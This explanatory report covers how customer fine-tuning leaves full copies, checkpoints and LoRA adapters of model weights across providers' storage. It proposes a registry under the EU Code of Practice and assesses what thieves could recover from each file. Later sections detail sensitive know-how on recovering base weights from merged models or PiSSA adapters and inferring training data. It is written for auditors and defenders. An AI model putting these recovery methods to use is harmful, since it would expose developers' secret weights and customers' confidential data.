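# Stored copies of model weights created by customer fine-tuning

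## Fine-tuned models and the files they leave behind

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Businesses use it to fit a general model to one task. The job site Indeed fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain its job recommendations and could then shorten its prompts by 80%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). Several AI developers and cloud companies have sold fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer uploads examples and the provider runs the training on its own machines.

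Every fine-tuning job leaves new files in the provider's storage. Some jobs produce a second complete model, as large as the original, while others produce a small supplement that works only with the original. Anyone who has to track, protect or delete these files needs to know which kind they have.

### Weights, checkpoints and bases

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. The weights are arranged in large tables, or matrices, and the model computes its output largely by multiplying its input by one matrix after another. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Training sets the values of a model's weights, so they are the product of most of the developer's spending on data, computing power and research. According to the US research organisation RAND (2024), a thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model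 and its architecture, meaning the layout into which the numbers fit, to use it without restriction. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at a particular moment. Training software writes checkpoints so that a run can resume after a crash, or an engineer can go back to an earlier version if later training made the model worse. A checkpoint saved partway through training is called an intermediate checkpoint. In April 2024, OpenAI began automatically saving one in each epoch (a pass through the customer's examples), so one job can leave several usable models behind.

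Fine-tuning starts from a model called the base, whose numbers are the base weights. The developer of a closed base keeps its weights secret, while anyone can download the weights of an open base. Secret weights can leak. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* recounts that the weights of Meta's original Llama model leaked in March 2023. Meta later released the weights of its successor, Llama 2, itself.

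### Full fine-tunes

In full fine-tuning, training may change every weight, and each matrix W in the base is replaced by a new matrix W' of the same size. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives the method's main drawback as the size of the new model, which has as many parameters as the old one, all of which the provider has to store again for each task. The result is a complete copy, a set of weights that runs as a model without the base. *FFT*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists full model weights as the output and recommends the method for customers with large, high-quality datasets in fields far from what the base already handles.

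The delta is the difference between the new weights and the old, W' − W. For a full fine-tune, it has as many entries as the base. A provider that still has W can store the delta, usually compressed, and add it to W to rebuild W' when it needs the model.

### Adapters

Hu and colleagues suspected that the change fine-tuning makes to a matrix is much simpler than the matrix itself. Their method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product replaces the delta. The model then runs on W + BA. If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is the rank, a small number the engineer chooses. The job stores r × (d + k) new numbers for that matrix, while a full fine-tune stores d × k.

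A matrix with four rows and four columns is enough to show the arithmetic. At rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row:

```
W  =   2   0   1   3        B  =   1        A  =   1   0  -1   2
       1   1   0   2               0
       0   4   1   1               2
       3   2   2   0              -1

BA =   1   0  -1   2        W + BA  =   3   0   0   5
       0   0   0   0                    1   1   0   2
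       2   0  -2   4                    2   4  -1   5
      -1   0   1  -2                    2   2   3  -2
```

Each entry of BA is one number from B times one number from A. The entry in the third row and fourth column, for example, is 2 × 2 = 4. Eight stored numbers thus produce a change to a table of sixteen. The possible changes are limited, because every row of BA has to be a multiple of the single row A. A higher rank allows a wider range of changes but makes the file larger.

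Halving the count is a modest saving, but the saving grows quickly with the size of the matrix. GPT-3 has matrices with 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million entries. A rank-1 pair for such a matrix has 24,576 entries. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 and adapted only two kinds of matrix in the model, which reduced the GPT-3 checkpoint from 350 GB to 35 MB.

The adapter is the small file that holds all the B and A matrices. To run the model, the provider loads the base and the adapter together and adds their results. In the example, multiplying the input (1, 0, 0, 1) by W gives (5, 3, 1, 3). Multiplying the same input by A gives 3, and multiplying B by 3 gives (3, 0, 6, −3). Adding this to the result from W gives (8, 3, 7, 0). Real systems also multiply BA by a fixed scaling factor, which is 1 in the example. They start training with B at zero so that the adapted model initially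 matches the base exactly.

Because W never changes, many customers can share it. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that one server can keep a single base in memory beside many adapters and answer requests for all of them at once. To test whether customers lose quality this way, the company's researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with ranks from 1 to 512 and compared them with full fine-tunes. LoRA did equally well on small and medium-sized datasets, and in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems it did as well even at rank 1. It did worse when the dataset held more information than the adapter could store. Cloud operators have adopted this arrangement, and *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes enterprise systems in which thousands of specialised models run as adapters on one shared base.

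### Merged models

The provider can merge an adapter into the base weights by computing W + BA once for every matrix, saving the sums and loading those from then on. In the example, this means storing the bottom right table and discarding the rest. The merged table turns the input (1, 0, 0, 1) into (8, 3, 7, 0) in one multiplication. The usual reason for merging is to save the time that a separate adapter step would take.

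The merged model is again a complete copy, with as many numbers as the base. Hugging Face's *LoRA*, the manual for a widely used fine-tuning library, describes it as a standalone model. A provider that merges every customer's adapter can no longer share one base among them. *CaraServe* (2024), which describes a system for serving adapters, points out that serving n merged models takes n copies of the base. Merging is reversible. Hu and colleagues recover the original W by subtracting BA, so anyone with the merged model and its adapter can recover the base weights, apart from rounding.

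An auditor has to ask what the provider saved after training, as well as how it trained the model, because training with LoRA can leave either a small adapter or a complete copy of the model. In AWS's *LoRA*, one true-or-false setting, merge_weights, determines which is saved.

### Who holds the files

When a customer fine-tunes a closed base model, the provider loads the base weights on its own machines, trains on the customer's examples, writes the result to its own storage and registers it under a name. On its Azure service, Microsoft builds the name from the base model's name, the letters "ft" and the job number. The customer puts the registered name in its requests to get answers from the fine-tuned model but does not receive the weights. AWS's *Encryption of custom models*, which covers Amazon's Bedrock service, states that AWS manages and stores the customer's models.

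Customers do get some control over who can use their fine-tuned models. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* reference includes commands to create and delete permissions on a named checkpoint. Microsoft promises that a customer's fine-tuned models are available only to that customer, and AWS describes creating a "private copy" for each customer. These controls and commitments cover who may use a model, but not whether the stored file is a complete copy or an adapter, or how many other versions the provider keeps.

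The company that offers fine-tuning is sometimes different from the one that developed the model. Microsoft, for example, fine-tunes OpenAI's models for Azure customers and promises not to make the customers' training data available to OpenAI. Files derived from one company's closed base model can therefore be stored by another company.

When the base model is open, the customer can hold all the weights of the fine-tuned model. Nebius, a cloud provider, gives its customers a script for downloading their adapter, fetching the matching public base model from Hugging Face and merging the two on their own machines. The provider has no control over any copies made there.

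### Two secrets

A stolen fine-tune can expose two secrets, which usually belong to different parties. One is the developer's base weights, and the other is whatever the customer's examples taught the model, from a house style to confidential records. A full fine-tune or a merged model of a closed base contains both, but an adapter normally contains only the second.

Some adapter files do contain weights derived from the base model. Hugging Face's library lets users choose additional layers to train and save with the adapter, and the file then includes whole matrices that started as the base's own. The library also offers a variant called PiSSA, which sets the starting values of B and A from the strongest components of the base matrix, so an adapter saved in that form can contain part of the base.

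Training data can survive in the weights after the provider has deleted it. AWS does not keep a customer's examples on Bedrock once the job is complete, but it warns that the fine-tuned model can repeat some of them in its answers. Researchers measure a weaker kind of leak with membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in the training set. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), the test detected 83% of the training records of a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 while wrongly flagging 1% of other records. With LoRA, the detection rate was 1.5%, hardly better than guessing. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019 and this is one attack, so the gap is weak evidence that adapters are safe in general. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) assembles fifteen such attacks against LoRA models and strengthens six of them by comparing the fine-tuned model with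 its original base.

When the base model is open, only the customer's secret is at risk. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that its developer has already made public. However, an open base model does nothing to protect the customer's secret and may leave the customer somewhat worse off, since an attacker can download the base model that the stronger *LoRA-Leak* attacks require.

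### The number of derived models

OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. By April 2024, thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. This count is historical, as OpenAI has been closing the service in stages since May 2026. OpenAI also did not state in which form it stored the models, so the count may not equal the number of complete copies. It still shows roughly how many derived models one provider can accumulate in eight months.

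A developer that guards the original weights of a closed base model well can still lose them through one of these derivatives. RAND warns that thieves can take the weights from a less secure copy even if security is otherwise comprehensive, and a customer's full fine-tune or merged model is such a copy with some of its weights changed. The developer has to protect each derivative as it protects the original, or avoid creating it.

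## Listing every copy that a fine-tuning job creates

A provider can protect or delete only the copies it knows about, and a single fine-tuning job can leave weights in a dozen places. The customer can see some of these copies through the provider's interface, but only the provider's staff can see the rest, and the company that developed the base model may be unable to see them.

Suppose an insurer fine-tunes a closed base model to sort claims. The job saves three intermediate checkpoints and a finished model, and the insurer then runs the finished model in two regions. (A region is a group of data centres in one part of the world that a cloud company operates as a unit.)

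### The base loaded for training

When a fine-tuning job starts, the training machines read the base weights from the provider's permanent storage. They often keep a working copy on a fast disk nearby so that they can restart quickly. This copy is worth as much to a thief as the original, even if the job produces only a small adapter, and it stays on the disk after the job ends unless someone deletes it.

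The customer cannot normally see the working copy, and on some services the base model's developer cannot either. Amazon's Bedrock service has a separate "model deployment account" for each company whose models it runs. The companies cannot enter these accounts, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Fine-tuning jobs start from the same accounts, according to AWS Community's *Deep-dive within Amazon Bedrock security architecture*, a community post and so weaker evidence than official documentation. Customers can fine-tune Anthropic's Claude on Bedrock, according to the software company Tessl. To count the stored derivatives of Claude there, Anthropic would have to rely on AWS's records.

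### Checkpoints saved during the run

OpenAI saves what it calls a full model checkpoint at each epoch and keeps only the last three, according to its guide *Supervised fine-tuning*. The guide's sample job runs for ten epochs, so it would create ten checkpoints, of which OpenAI would keep three. The customer can send requests to each of the three by name. The last one comes from the end of training, so its weights should match those of the finished model, but OpenAI does not state whether it stores those weights once or twice. Despite the word "full", each checkpoint could be either a complete copy of the model or an adapter, because a provider can run either one under a single name.

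Customers can list these checkpoints. The call described in OpenAI's *List fine-tuning checkpoints* returns each checkpoint's name, creation time, training step and fine-tuning job. The sample name `ft:gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18:my-org:custom-suffix:7q8mpxmy:ckpt-step-1000` identifies the base version, the customer and the step. Microsoft's similar call for Azure returns ten checkpoints at a time by default, according to Microsoft's *List fine-tuning checkpoints*. An auditor who reads only the first reply can miss the rest, but the reply includes a field that shows whether more remain.

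Amazon handles Nova, its own family of closed models, differently. Customers can fine-tune Nova in SageMaker, AWS's service for training models. When a job ends, SageMaker writes a small file called a manifest to the customer's storage, with the address of the trained checkpoint. The checkpoint is in an account that AWS manages, in a storage area AWS calls an escrow bucket. AWS's *Iterative Training* explains that AWS does not copy the checkpoint into the customer's account because Nova's weights are proprietary. The customer can still use it for evaluation, serving or more training. AWS charges the customer for the storage, so the bill is a second way to notice a forgotten checkpoint.

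Customers often train in several rounds, each starting from the previous round's checkpoint. AWS suggests planning for three to five rounds and keeps every checkpoint until someone deletes it. A five-round project can therefore leave five trained models, even if the customer uses only one. Every round must use the same method, either LoRA or full fine-tuning, so an auditor who knows the first round's method knows it for the rest.

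Some checkpoints exist only so that training can resume after a crash, and they may not appear in any list of usable models. HyperPod, SageMaker's service for training on large clusters, can frequently save checkpoints in the machines' main memory and copy some of them to permanent storage at intervals (AWS, *Announcing Managed Tiered Checkpointing for Amazon SageMaker HyperPod*, 2025). A provider that records only the checkpoints offered to customers will miss these copies.

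Counting files can also give the wrong number of checkpoints. When many machines train a model together, each may save its own piece of the model, called a shard, and an engineer can later join the shards into one set of files. AutoModel, a training tool from NVIDIA, can join the shards for every checkpoint, only the final one, or none. If it joins them for every checkpoint, each checkpoint is stored both as shards and as a joined set. Either version is enough to rebuild the model, so the registry should count both.

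### The finished model

When training ends, the provider registers the finished model and shows it to the customer. Microsoft stores a fine-tuned model free of charge until the customer wants to run it, so customers may forget that an unused model still exists because they aren't billed for it.

A finished Nova model can be stored in two places. Customers can import a model they trained in SageMaker into Bedrock, where AWS manages and stores it, according to AWS's *Encryption of imported custom models*. The checkpoint in the escrow bucket remains until someone deletes it. The same weights therefore probably exist twice under different names, and deleting one copy would leave the other.

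Providers seldom state whether the finished model is an adapter or a complete copy. Nova is a partial exception, since AWS lets the customer choose between LoRA and full fine-tuning (*Customizing Amazon Nova models on SageMaker AI*). Bedrock offers on-demand use, where the customer pays per request, only for Nova models trained with parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA, according to AWS's *Customize Amazon Nova in Amazon SageMaker AI* (2025). A customized Nova model that runs on demand is therefore not a full fine-tune, but one that runs on reserved capacity may still have been trained with LoRA.

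For other models on Bedrock, the form in which Bedrock stores the tuned weights is unclear. OpenAI's fine-tuning guide and Microsoft's deployment guide do not specify the form either. Tessl reports that Google still sells managed fine-tuning of its Gemini models through Vertex AI. A customer there should ask Google where it stores the tuned weights and in what form.

### Deployments and other regions

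Model weights have to be near the processors that run them, so deploying a model in a new region creates another copy there. Microsoft lets a customer train a model in one region and deploy it in another. The customer can also deploy it to a different subscription, which is a separate unit for billing and permissions, or to a different tenant, which is usually another organisation's directory of users and accounts. Deploying across tenants requires credentials from both. The new deployment belongs to the destination account, so someone who lists only the source account's deployments will not find it.

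Some Azure options can also create copies in other regions that the customer did not request. Microsoft sells a cheaper option called global training, under which it may copy the training data and the resulting weights to another region (davevoutila, 2025, *Azure OpenAI Fine Tuning is Everywhere*). The post, on Microsoft's product blog, does not name the region. Microsoft also warns that under Global Standard deployments it may temporarily store a customer's weights outside the customer's chosen geography. A customer that needs a complete list of locations should use the regional versions of both services. Microsoft keeps data in the deployed region under the regional Standard deployment type.

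A model fine-tuned on Bedrock is available only in the region and account that created it until someone copies it, according to AWS's *Copy a customized or shared model to use in a Region* (2026). An account that receives a shared model also has to copy it to a region before using it. The copy gets its own name and can have its own encryption key, as AWS's *Copy a model to a Region* shows. Customers can list past copying jobs and write a policy that limits which regions staff can copy a model to, using the permissions in AWS's *Fulfill prerequisites to copy models*. The insurer's copy in a second region would appear on Bedrock as a separate model with a record of its origin, while on Azure it might appear only as a deployment.

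Bedrock customers can also use encryption keys to count copies. If the insurer uses a customer-managed key, which it controls and can revoke, Bedrock needs a standing permission, called a grant, to use that key. AWS creates one long-lived grant for each fine-tuned or copied model and retires it when someone deletes the model. It also creates short-lived grants for copying a model and for reserving capacity to run it. These events appear in the insurer's activity log, so the insurer can check whether every grant belongs to a model it knows. By default, however, AWS encrypts models with its own keys, and customers cannot audit how AWS uses those keys.

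In ordinary SageMaker training jobs for Nova, customers can supply their own encryption key. On HyperPod, AWS keeps the checkpoints in a bucket that it manages and does not support customer-managed keys there, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on SageMaker HyperPod*. Two customers who fine-tune the same Nova model can therefore have quite different records of what happened to the weights.

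Deleting a deployment does not remove the stored model. Microsoft deletes a fine-tuned model's deployment after 15 days without use but keeps the model so the customer can redeploy it. A list of active deployments therefore undercounts the stored weights.

### Caches, container images and backups

The remaining copies are byproducts of running a large service. Loading hundreds of gigabytes over a network is slow, so a serving machine may keep recently used weights in a serving cache on its own disk. A service with ten of these machines in a region can have ten cached copies there, and some may remain after the deployment has moved to other machines. Prompt caching, which Microsoft offers for fine-tuned models, avoids reprocessing the opening of a prompt and does not store another set of weights.

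Engineers can also put weights into a container image, a package with everything a server needs to start a program. The server can then start without downloading the weights separately, but every stored version of the image also contains a copy of them. The software team usually owns the image store and may not think of it as a place where models are kept.

A provider's backups often have separate administrators and schedules, and may be in another region. Some customers create long-term copies themselves. AWS suggests moving old Nova checkpoints to its Glacier archive to save money, and a customer that does so can see the archived checkpoints. OpenAI's fine-tuning guide and Microsoft's deployment guide describe no way for customers to list the provider's own backups, cached weights or container images. An auditor has to get this information from the provider's engineers, preferably with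 the backup schedule and a search of the image store.

A cloud storage service also keeps duplicate blocks of each file on several disks in case hardware fails. Counting these separately would add little, because the same credentials give access to all of them and the service manages them as one file. A useful rule is to count a copy separately if someone could read, move or delete it without affecting the others.

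### The EU's registry measure

European regulators have encouraged the largest AI developers to keep such a list. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories.

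The security measures in the Code's safety and security chapter (reproduced in the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) apply only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs to this category if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led the Code's drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models.

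Appendix 4.2 of the chapter lists six objectives for protecting "unreleased model parameters" (parameters are essentially what this report calls weights). The first is "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters across all devices and locations". Signatories are to achieve it by keeping a secure internal registry of every device and location where they store parameters. They may use another method that achieves the same objective, but they must then justify the choice in a report to the EU's AI Office.

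Several other objectives would help keep such a registry accurate. Signatories are to set up alerts for copying to devices they do not manage, encrypt parameters in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only into non-persistent memory. A serving machine that kept decrypted weights on its disk would not meet the last requirement.

The Code does not define "unreleased", but signatories have to maintain their security measures until they make a model's parameters publicly available for download or securely delete them. The term therefore probably covers a model that the public can use online but cannot download. Secure deletion also depends on the registry, since a company cannot show that it has deleted every copy if it does not know how many it had.

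A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. This may exempt many customer models, because providers often offer fine-tuning on older or smaller base models. The newest models Microsoft lists for fine-tuned deployments, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, date from April 2025, and downloadable models have very probably surpassed at least the smallest versions. Providers still have reason to list exempt copies, because even a weak model can contain a customer's confidential information after fine-tuning.

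The wording also creates a practical problem for developers whose models run on another company's cloud, because "all devices and locations" is not limited to the developer's own machines. If a developer cannot access the accounts where a cloud company stores derivatives of the developer's model, it would need the cloud company to supply the registry entries, or at least to confirm that it keeps an equivalent registry. The Code does not require signatories to show the registry to customers.

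### Whether adapters count

A customer's full fine-tune fits the Code's language fairly well. According to the Code's glossary, one model can have many versions, including "versions fine-tuned for different purposes", and "model" refers to the relevant versions as the context requires. A full fine-tune is such a version, and its weights are clearly parameters.

It is less clear whether the commitment covers adapters. An adapter's numbers are parameters in the ordinary technical sense, since training sets them and the model computes with them. Together with the base, they make up a fine-tuned version of the model. However, the commitment is about the theft and unauthorised release of dangerous models, and an ordinary adapter does not run without its base. The exemption is also based on comparing the capabilities of models, and an adapter alone has none to compare. Signatories agree to interpret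 the Code according to its purpose of reducing systemic risk, which would favour leaving ordinary adapters out. But neither the appendix nor the glossary mentions adapters, so the question remains open.

Providers should register adapters anyway. Adding an entry takes almost no effort, and some adapter files contain weights copied from the base model. An engineer can also merge an adapter with the base model to make a complete copy in one step, without starting a training job that others would notice. If the registry lists the adapter, an auditor knows where to look for merged copies.

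### A sample registry and count

The Code specifies only that the registry should cover devices and locations. To be useful for fine-tuned models, it also has to record what each file is and where it came from. The simplest design has one entry for each distinct set of weights and lists all its locations. If the insurer's job was a full fine-tune, the entry for its finished model might look like this:

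```
Name           claims-sorter, finished model
Form           Full fine-tune (complete copy), 350 GB
Base version   Large-2, version of 3 March 2026 (closed)
Customer       Example Insurance
Parent job     Job 4417, trained from the base
Locations      1. Main model store, Sweden
               2. Regional model store, eastern US
               3. Serving cache, Sweden
               4. Serving cache, eastern US
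               5. Backup store, Ireland
Key            Customer-managed key C-102 (locations 1, 2 and 5)
               Provider's key P-9 (locations 3 and 4)
Expiry date    30 June 2027
Fingerprint    7c1e...90ab
```

The security team can tell from the form whether a thief would get a working model. The base version identifies whose secret a theft would expose, and the parent job links the model to its checkpoints and any earlier rounds of training. The key shows who could make the file unreadable by revoking access. The expiry date is the day the provider intends to delete the file.

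The fingerprint is a short code computed from a weight file. Identical files have the same fingerprint, so the provider can recognise a copy that someone has renamed. The provider has to compute it before encryption, because encrypting the same file with two keys produces different results. It also needs a separate fingerprint for each storage format, since a sharded checkpoint and a joined one contain the same weights in different files.

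The table counts the copies from the whole job. It assumes one cached copy in each region and one backup of everything in the main model store.

| Place | Copies | Who can see that they exist |
|---|---|---|
| Base loaded for training | 1 | Provider |
| Intermediate checkpoints | 3 | Customer and provider |
| Finished model | 1 | Customer and provider |
| Stored copy in the second region | 1 | Provider; the customer sees a model on Bedrock, or a deployment on Azure |
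| Serving caches | 2 | Provider |
| Backups of the checkpoints and finished model | 4 | Provider |
| **Total** | **12** | |

The insurer can see at most five of the twelve. In general, with c checkpoints, r regions, s cached copies per region and b backups, the total is:

```
1 + (c + 1) × (1 + b) + (r − 1) + r × s
```

For the insurer, the total is 1 + 4 × 2 + 1 + 2 = 12 copies. If four serving machines in each region cache the model, the total rises to 18. Intermediate checkpoints and their backups account for 6 of the original 12.

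Since the insurer's job was a full fine-tune, all twelve copies are complete. One is a copy of the base model, and the other eleven are derived from it. If the job had produced adapters instead, those eleven would be small files. The provider would still need the base model on the training machines and in each serving region, but it could share the serving copies among many customers.

### Finding what the registry misses

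A registry can miss copies that engineers make by hand when something goes wrong, so the provider has to compare it regularly with records from other systems.

The most direct check is to add up the sizes in the registry for each store and subtract the total from what the storage system measures. Suppose a store should contain four adapters of 35 MB each, the size Hu and colleagues reported for GPT-3, for a total of 140 MB. If the system measures about 350 GB, someone has probably saved a merged model there, because that is the size of the complete GPT-3 checkpoint. The provider needs to take care with checkpoints for resuming training, which often include extra numbers that the training software uses and can be several times larger than the weights alone.

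This method works badly for small files. An unlisted 35 MB adapter is easy to overlook in a store with hundreds of terabytes of complete models. To find it, the provider has to list every file in the store and compare each file's fingerprint with the registry.

Other records can show gaps that storage totals do not:

- A deployment may run a model that has no entry.
- The log may show a copying job to a region that is missing from the model's locations.
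- An encryption key may have an active grant for a model that the registry marks as deleted.
- An entry may name a parent job whose own checkpoints were never registered.

An entry without a file is also a warning, because someone may have deleted the file without updating the registry or moved it somewhere the registry does not cover.

A customer can lose access to a fine-tuned model before the provider deletes its weights. OpenAI will stop existing customers from creating fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027, and they can use their fine-tuned models only until OpenAI retires the base models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* defines a shutdown as the point when a model is no longer accessible, which is not the same as deleting its weights. After a shutdown, a customer can't check whether its model still exists by sending it a request, and has to rely on the provider's registry.

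## Judging what a thief could do with each kind of file

Complete copies are far more useful to a thief than ordinary adapters or deltas, which contain only changes to weights the thief still lacks. But some adapters reveal more than others, and several merged models together can reveal more than a single merged model.

### Complete copies

A full fine-tune or a merged model of a closed base has nearly all of the base's abilities, because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026) reports that the change is typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the base weights, and gives the example of an image model fine-tuned on pictures of cars.

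Most of the base model's structure also survives fine-tuning. Any matrix is a sum of rank-1 matrices called singular components, each with a strength called its singular value. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) compares these values in Llama 3 8B before and after training on common-sense questions. The largest values grew, while the rest stayed much the same.

Even small changes to a model's weights can do damage. Fine-tuning for one task routinely weakens abilities that the training data didn't cover, according to *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026). It can also weaken the model's safety training. A stolen customer model may therefore perform worse than the base model outside the customer's field. The paper describes a way to repair some of the damage while keeping what the customer's training improved. But the repair requires the difference between the fine-tuned weights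 and the base weights, so a thief who has only the fine-tuned model can't use it.

A complete copy also exposes the customer's private training data, because the thief can query the model as often as they like. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tests this on LLaDA-8B, a model that fills gaps in a text instead of writing from left to right. The researchers trained it for five epochs on emails from the energy company Enron, then tried four ways of extracting them. Precision (the share of extracted text that was correct) rose from near zero before the training to between 18% and 35% afterwards.

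An intermediate checkpoint of a full fine-tune is also a complete copy of the model, even if the customer rejected it. The insurer in the earlier example might discard a checkpoint because it sorts claims badly, but that checkpoint would still write, translate and program about as well as the base model. A thief who wants a general model might prefer an early checkpoint, because its weights differ less from the base. An early checkpoint also probably exposes less about the customer, since the model has had less time to memorise the training examples.

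### Adapters without their base

A stolen adapter can't be used to run the model without the base. In the earlier worked example, a thief with B and A could calculate the adapter's part of the output but not the base's. The thief also couldn't work out W from BA, because the same adapter could be added to any table of that size.

In a real model, the problem gets worse with depth. Each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, so a thief without the base lacks the correct input even for the second layer. Another model of the same shape is a poor substitute because the adapter's corrections fit one particular set of weights. A delta has the same limitation, however large it is.

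The adapter file still contains some information about the base. A thief can read the adapter's rank and the size of each matrix it modifies from the shapes of B and A, and can count the adapted layers because the file labels each pair with its layer. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) worked out the rank and the adapted layers of 15 image-model fine-tunes by examining files from a public site, in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*.

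These numbers can be enough to estimate the size of a closed model, which developers often keep secret. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so an adapter for two matrices in every layer would contain 192 pairs, each with a width of 12,288. In GPT-3's design, a layer has about 12 × width² weights:

```
12 × 96 × 12,288²  =  about 174 billion
```

The true figure is 175 billion. The estimate would be much less accurate for a model with a different design, especially if the adapter skips some of the model's layers. The estimate also doesn't help the thief run the model.

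### Traces of the training data

An adapter is trained on the customer's examples, and researchers have extracted information about such examples from an adapter's weights alone. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) predicted how many images had been used to fine-tune Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. Their program compares the singular values of an unknown adapter with those of adapters whose dataset sizes are known. This works because a model overfits a small dataset faster, which leaves larger changes in the weights.

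The predicted dataset size was off by an average of 0.36 images for datasets of 1 to 6 images, 1.48 for datasets of up to 50, and about 42 for datasets of up to 1,000. The program chose from only five or six possible sizes in each test, so predicting an arbitrary size would be harder. The experiments covered only image models.

The subject of the training data can leave traces too. *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) shows that adapter weights differ clearly with the artistic style of the training images. In *W2T* (2026), Han, Neri and colleagues trained a program to recognise from an adapter attributes of its training data, such as facial features in photographs. Many different pairs of B and A give the same product. For example, doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves the model unchanged. The program therefore converts each adapter into a standard form first.

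Han and colleagues measured how often the program gave a higher score to an adapter with an attribute than to one without it, where guessing would give 50%. It did so 90% of the time for faces and 74% for birds, but only 61% for emotions in text. For adapters trained on a school science test, the program predicted the model's score to within about 0.3 percentage points on average, without running the model.

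*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (Rane, 2026) found similarly mixed results for text adapters. Rane made 36 adapters for a small Qwen model from 18 public datasets in five fields, including medicine and computer code. A classifier using only the weights named the right field for an unfamiliar dataset 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The cautious margin of error ran from 19% to 64%, so this may have been luck. Accuracy rose to 61% using the running model's internal signals and 64% using its answers.

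Recognising a familiar dataset was much easier. If Rane's classifier had already been given another adapter from the same dataset, it matched every new adapter to the right one of the 18 datasets, even when the new adapter was trained on a fresh sample of the data. A thief who suspects that a customer trained on a particular dataset might be able to confirm it this way.

These methods are less useful to someone who steals a single adapter for a closed base. Each one needs a collection of labelled adapters, normally for the same base, and a thief without the base cannot train their own. Buying fine-tuning from the provider would not help, since customers do not receive the files. But a thief who took a whole store of adapters might have enough, and a stolen copy of the registry could supply the labels, starting with model names like "claims-sorter".

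Attacks that look for individual records usually have to run the model, so they need the base model as well. *LoRA-Leak* reports AUC scores for its membership tests on Llama 2 adapters of 0.765 for news articles, 0.721 for chat conversations and 0.775 for medical exam questions. AUC is the chance that the test ranks a training record above a record the model did not train on, and guessing gives 0.5.

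These scores are compatible with the 1.5% detection rate in the GPT-2 test described earlier. AUC measures ranking across all records, while the GPT-2 test counted only detections at a very low rate of false alarms. An attack can beat guessing overall and still identify few records with confidence. *LoRA-Leak* also tested four defences, two of which reduced the leak while keeping the model useful: dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and leaving certain layers out of the fine-tuning.

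It is less certain whether a thief with both files could extract the text of the examples. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that LoRA models were highly resistant to extraction, even under a loose definition of memorising. But *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports substantial memorisation with LoRA after 20 epochs. Memorisation was much lower when the researchers joined the examples together during training. A provider therefore cannot rely on LoRA alone to prevent extraction, since the number of epochs and the arrangement of the examples also matter.

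Image adapters can leak the pictures they were trained on. In *Risks When Sharing LoRA Fine-Tuned Diffusion Model Weights* (2024), Yao used a neural network to reconstruct private images from fine-tuned weights. For a customer who trained on photographs of real people, this is far more serious than leaking the number or style of the images.

### Adapters that contain parts of the base

Some adapter files include whole layers, which can be large. These may include the embedding layer, a table that turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, and the output layer, which turns the model's final numbers into predictions of the next word.

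GPT-3's vocabulary has 50,257 entries, so its embedding table has about 618 million weights. The table is only 0.35% of the model and would not run on its own, but it is part of what the developer keeps secret. At two bytes per weight, it would take up about 1.2 GB, compared with 35 MB for the adapter Hu and colleagues made. An auditor can find files that contain such a table by comparing each file's size with the size expected from its rank and widths.

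PiSSA adapters are harder to recognise because they look like ordinary ones. Meng, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *PiSSA*, move the strongest singular components of W into B and A before training and freeze only the remainder. Training then adjusts the most influential part of the matrix, and the model learned faster in their tests. A matrix with two rows and two columns shows what ends up in the file:

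```
W  =  5  3      Strongest     =  4  4      Remainder  =   1  -1
      3  5      component        4  4                    -1   1

Starting values:   B  =  2      A  =  2  2
                         2
```

Suppose training changes the lower number in B from 2 to 2.5. If the provider saves the trained B and A directly, a thief can multiply them to get a table with the rows (4, 4) and (5, 5), which is close to the strongest component of W. The thief still cannot rebuild W without the remainder.

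The alternative is to save the difference from the start, so that the adapter works with the unmodified base like any other. One might expect this to remove the base's numbers from the file, but it makes the leak exact. Meng and colleagues place the starting values next to the trained ones, with a minus sign on one side:

```
Saved B  =  2.0  2      Saved A  =   2   2      Product  =  0  0
            2.5  2                  -2  -2                  1  1
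```

The product of B and A is the correct change to W. But the second column of B is the original starting column, and the second row of A is the original starting row with its sign reversed. The thief can multiply this column by this row and reverse the sign to recover the matrix with rows (4, 4) and (4, 4), which is exactly the strongest component of W.

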